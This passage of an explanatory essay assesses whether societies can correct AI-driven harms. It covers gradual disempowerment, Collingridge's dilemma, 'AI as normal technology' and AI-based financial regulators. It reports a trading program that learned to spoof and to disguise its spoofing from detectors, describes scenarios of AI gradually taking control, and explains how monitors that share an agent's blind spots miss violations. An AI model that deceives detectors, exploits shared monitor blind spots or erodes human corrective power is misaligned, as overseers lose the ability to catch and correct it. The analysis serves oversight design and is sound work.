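| People permanently lose the power to change the rules | Conjectured |

The obvious remedies can make other parts of the problem worse. If a government replaces lost wages with a monthly payment, people can buy food again, but they depend on the government for their income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They also expect AI to write more of what people read and provide more of their companionship. Voters might then rely on AI systems at the diagnosis stage of the correction loop, to tell them whether anything had gone wrong.

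They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity for years. In an economic model they use as an illustration, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, but wages collapse before automation is complete.

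Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually hands control to AI and dies out as a result. The figure is one researcher's judgment, since there are no comparable events from which to calculate it. Their own, more cautious conclusion is that the risk is substantial and nobody has a plausible plan for removing it.

### How correction can become impossible without a large failure

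Neither scenario needs a crash. Suppose each new use of agents costs a regulator 3 percent of its remaining capacity to intervene, perhaps because its experts leave or because another essential service can no longer stop for an inspection. After n such steps, the regulator keeps

0.97^n

of its original capacity. After 23 steps it has slightly less than half. If enforcing a major reform takes half, the 23rd step makes the reform impossible, although it was no larger than the first and may have harmed nobody. In the deadline calculation in the first section, the worst possible loss grew until society could not absorb it. Here, the losses can stay small while society's ability to deal with them shrinks.

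The 3 percent figure is invented. Regulators can also gain capacity, as the American government did after 1929. The danger is changes that are each too small to prompt a response, like the overcharge at German gas stations.

If the scenarios happened as their inventors describe them, they would fare as follows on the five tests.

| Test | Production web | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | No. It ends in extinction | Perhaps. People might live comfortably without power |
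| Reversible | Only until people need the firms to survive | Only while people can still make governments act |
| Visible | Poorly. Cheap goods look like success | Poorly. Incomes and services may improve for years |
| Corrected before a worse one | No | No |
| Leaves the corrector intact | No. Governments cannot enforce their rules | No. Governments stay strong but stop answering to people |

These two ways of losing corrective institutions require different safeguards. A stronger government would help against a production web, but it could worsen gradual disempowerment if citizens had no influence over it.

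### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have formed around it, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

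He wanted people to choose technologies they could correct after a mistake, rather than try to predict the harms better. His writings suggest four conditions for this.

| Condition | An economy that depends on AI agents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring is cheap | Mixed. Software can record every action, but the owners keep the records and may not read them |
| Errors cost little | Usually true for a wrong price, not for leaked data or a power failure |
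| Change is quick | Only while someone else can still do the agents' work |
| Change is cheap | True for replacing one model with a similar one, less so for doing without agents |

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge preferred many small units to a few large ones, and distrusted technologies that need long preparation, heavy investment and special infrastructure. An AI agent is a small unit that a firm can drop in an afternoon, but it depends on huge models and data centers that thousands of other firms may also rely on. Collingridge also thought competition could make technology harder to correct, because firms may compete to improve the dominant design and stop exploring alternatives.

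The last two conditions can fail quickly, as in the invented case of a payroll company that replaces 200 clerks with agents and saves $10 million a year. Five years later, the company discovers that the agents are miscalculating pensions. It can switch them off at once, but nobody left at the company knows how to run the payroll. A more careful competitor has kept 20 clerks who regularly practice running the payroll, so it can pay at least the most urgent wages by hand. Keeping them costs $1 million a year, which leaves the competitor with higher costs in every year without a failure.

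*Collingridge and Educational Technology* (Croy, 1996) made this a general objection to Collingridge, pointing out that keeping a decision easy to correct is expensive. Firms in a market will tend to cut that expense unless all of them have to bear it. Regulators already make banks hold capital against losses, and they could require firms that provide essential services to keep a working substitute for their agents.

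History gives some reason for optimism. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, industrial democracies have often overcome Collingridge's dilemma. For example, they managed to regulate exhaust fumes even after millions of dirty cars were on the road. A new machine often does harm in a familiar way, such as by releasing a known pollutant, so regulators don't have to understand the whole machine. Aviation and nuclear power are less predictable, but a few competent operators run them, and almost everyone accepts strict precautions.

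The article puts artificial intelligence among the harder cases because the term covers many different activities whose risks depend on how people use them. That is too pessimistic about agents committing fraud, break-ins and price fixing, which are familiar harms that existing laws already cover in large part. A loss of public influence is much closer to the article's description of a hard case. The successes also had an advantage that neither scenario allows for. Carmakers lobbied against exhaust rules, but air pollution did not make governments less dependent on the public.

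### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against both scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. Such changes are slow because an invention has to be made into a useful product, and then organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because customers and regulators there demand proof that it is safe.

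They also reject the premise that people will become unnecessary. They expect a growing share of human work to be deciding what AI should do and checking that it does so, as machines take over more tasks. People can keep control through audits, limited permissions and automatic cutoffs, even if they do not review each action. Businesses have their own reason to want this control, because an uncontrolled agent is a bad product. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its California permit after an accident in 2023 and later stopped running taxis, while its more cautious competitor Waymo expanded.

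They recommend resilience, much as Aaron Wildavsky did. They would strengthen the many institutions that absorb shocks, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies because that would concentrate power and let one failure affect everyone. Resilience would also address part of Kulveit and colleagues' concern, since a society with many independent institutions that can correct mistakes is harder to disempower.

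In a September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that a normal technology can still be disruptive and unpredictable. Two months later they wrote an article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses people. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly all human mental work would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years. They still disagreed about how likely that was.

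The incidents of 2026 give some support to each side. OpenAI left its monitoring software off during dangerous tests, and Amazon's engineers gave a coding agent broad permissions, so organizations do not always insist on control before they use agents. But after the failures, OpenAI paused training and shelved a model, as a business that wants controllable products would. The length of the tasks models can manage also grew quickly, but that does not show how fast companies reorganize around this ability.

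Slow adoption does not by itself answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because their scenario is gradual by definition. Forty years would be plenty of time to correct problems if people used it, but the payroll company had five years and became more dependent during them. The argument fails if people remain necessary, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or if voters use the extra time to protect their influence.

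### Regulators with AI of their own

AI could also speed up correction. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of software to oversee AI in finance. Monitors beside each model could stop it within milliseconds, and each firm would combine its monitors' reports. Regulators would run their own agents to look for patterns across firms, such as collusion, that no single firm could see. Independent auditors would check the other three layers.

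The regulator could also send a new limit directly to the firms' software, which would have to apply it. After the Flash Crash, American traders waited 35 months for price bands on individual shares. With this system, a regulator that had the legal authority and a tested rule might put the rule into effect in minutes. Building the system would take longer, since even the consolidated audit trail, which only records orders, took ten years.

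The evidence that such software can catch misconduct comes from earlier simulations. In one, a trading program given only the goal of making a profit learned to spoof, as Navinder Sarao had done. Another learned to disguise its spoofing as honest trading. Researchers then added a second program to detect the disguise, and the first had to trade honestly. Kurshan and colleagues explain where such detectors would fit among their four layers, but they did not test the layers together, so their claim that the system would contain harmful behavior in real time remains a prediction.

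They also warn that financial firms depend on a few suppliers' models, which makes both the firms and their regulators vulnerable to the same attack. Unintentional errors can also affect both. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* explains that when similar models fail together, their agreement looks like confirmation. A regulator might take agreement between an agent and its monitor as a sign that nothing is wrong.

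Let m be the share of ordinary violations that a monitor misses, and s the share of violations that come from a blind spot it has in common with the agent. It then misses

s + (1 − s) × m

of them. A monitor with m = 5 percent and no shared blind spots misses 50 violations in 1,000. If 30 percent of the violations come from a shared blind spot, it misses 335. A second monitor built on the same model would not help with the 300 that come from the blind spot.

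Research suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models erred in similar ways even when different companies had built them. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a monitor from another supplier is independent. The tests consisted mainly of exam questions, so the figure may differ for fraud or hacking.

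Before relying on a monitor, regulators could measure how much its blind spots overlap with the agents'. They could plant known violations in a test market and record which ones the agents notice when asked to check their own work. If the monitor misses 5 percent of all the violations but 40 percent of those the agents also miss, it shares many of their blind spots. Kurshan and colleagues recommend mixing different designs, including simple fixed rules. A fixed limit on losses doesn't use a model, so it can't share the agents' model errors. The safeguard that stopped the E-mini's fall in 2010 was about as simple.

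Faster regulation can also have the effect Kulveit and colleagues fear. If officials rely on AI to detect violations, draft rules and judge whether they work, they may approve decisions they no longer understand. To correct a mistake in such a system, a regulator would need staff who could do the work without AI, as the payroll company needed clerks.

### Evidence that would separate the views

Rapid growth, cheap goods and rising wages fit both views, because both scenarios begin with prosperity. The fact that American voters could still replace Congress in 2026 also fits both. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more specific measures, including labor's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. The table includes one of these measures along with other tests.

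| Evidence | If AI is a normal technology | If people are losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of national income | Roughly stable, as people move to new work | Falls for many years while output grows |
| Shutdown drills | Essential services keep running without their agents | Services fail, or firms say a drill is too dangerous |
| Correction lag for similar incidents | Stable or shorter as regulators learn | Longer, even when the cause is known |
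| Governments that rely on taxes from AI companies | Respond to voters as much as others do | Respond less |
| Agents' warnings to their owners | Owners act on them | Owners agree with them but carry on because competitors do |

None of these would settle the question alone. Labor's share could fall because companies gained market power, and a regulator might respond slowly because it had too little money. A shutdown drill is the most direct test, because it shows whether people could still act if they wanted to. A government could begin with a single tax office or hospital and repeat the drill every year to see whether recovery took longer.

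Drills and planted violations would give results within months, before most firms depend on agents. Labor's share of income and the behavior of governments might take decades to show a clear trend, and by then correction could be very difficult or impossible.
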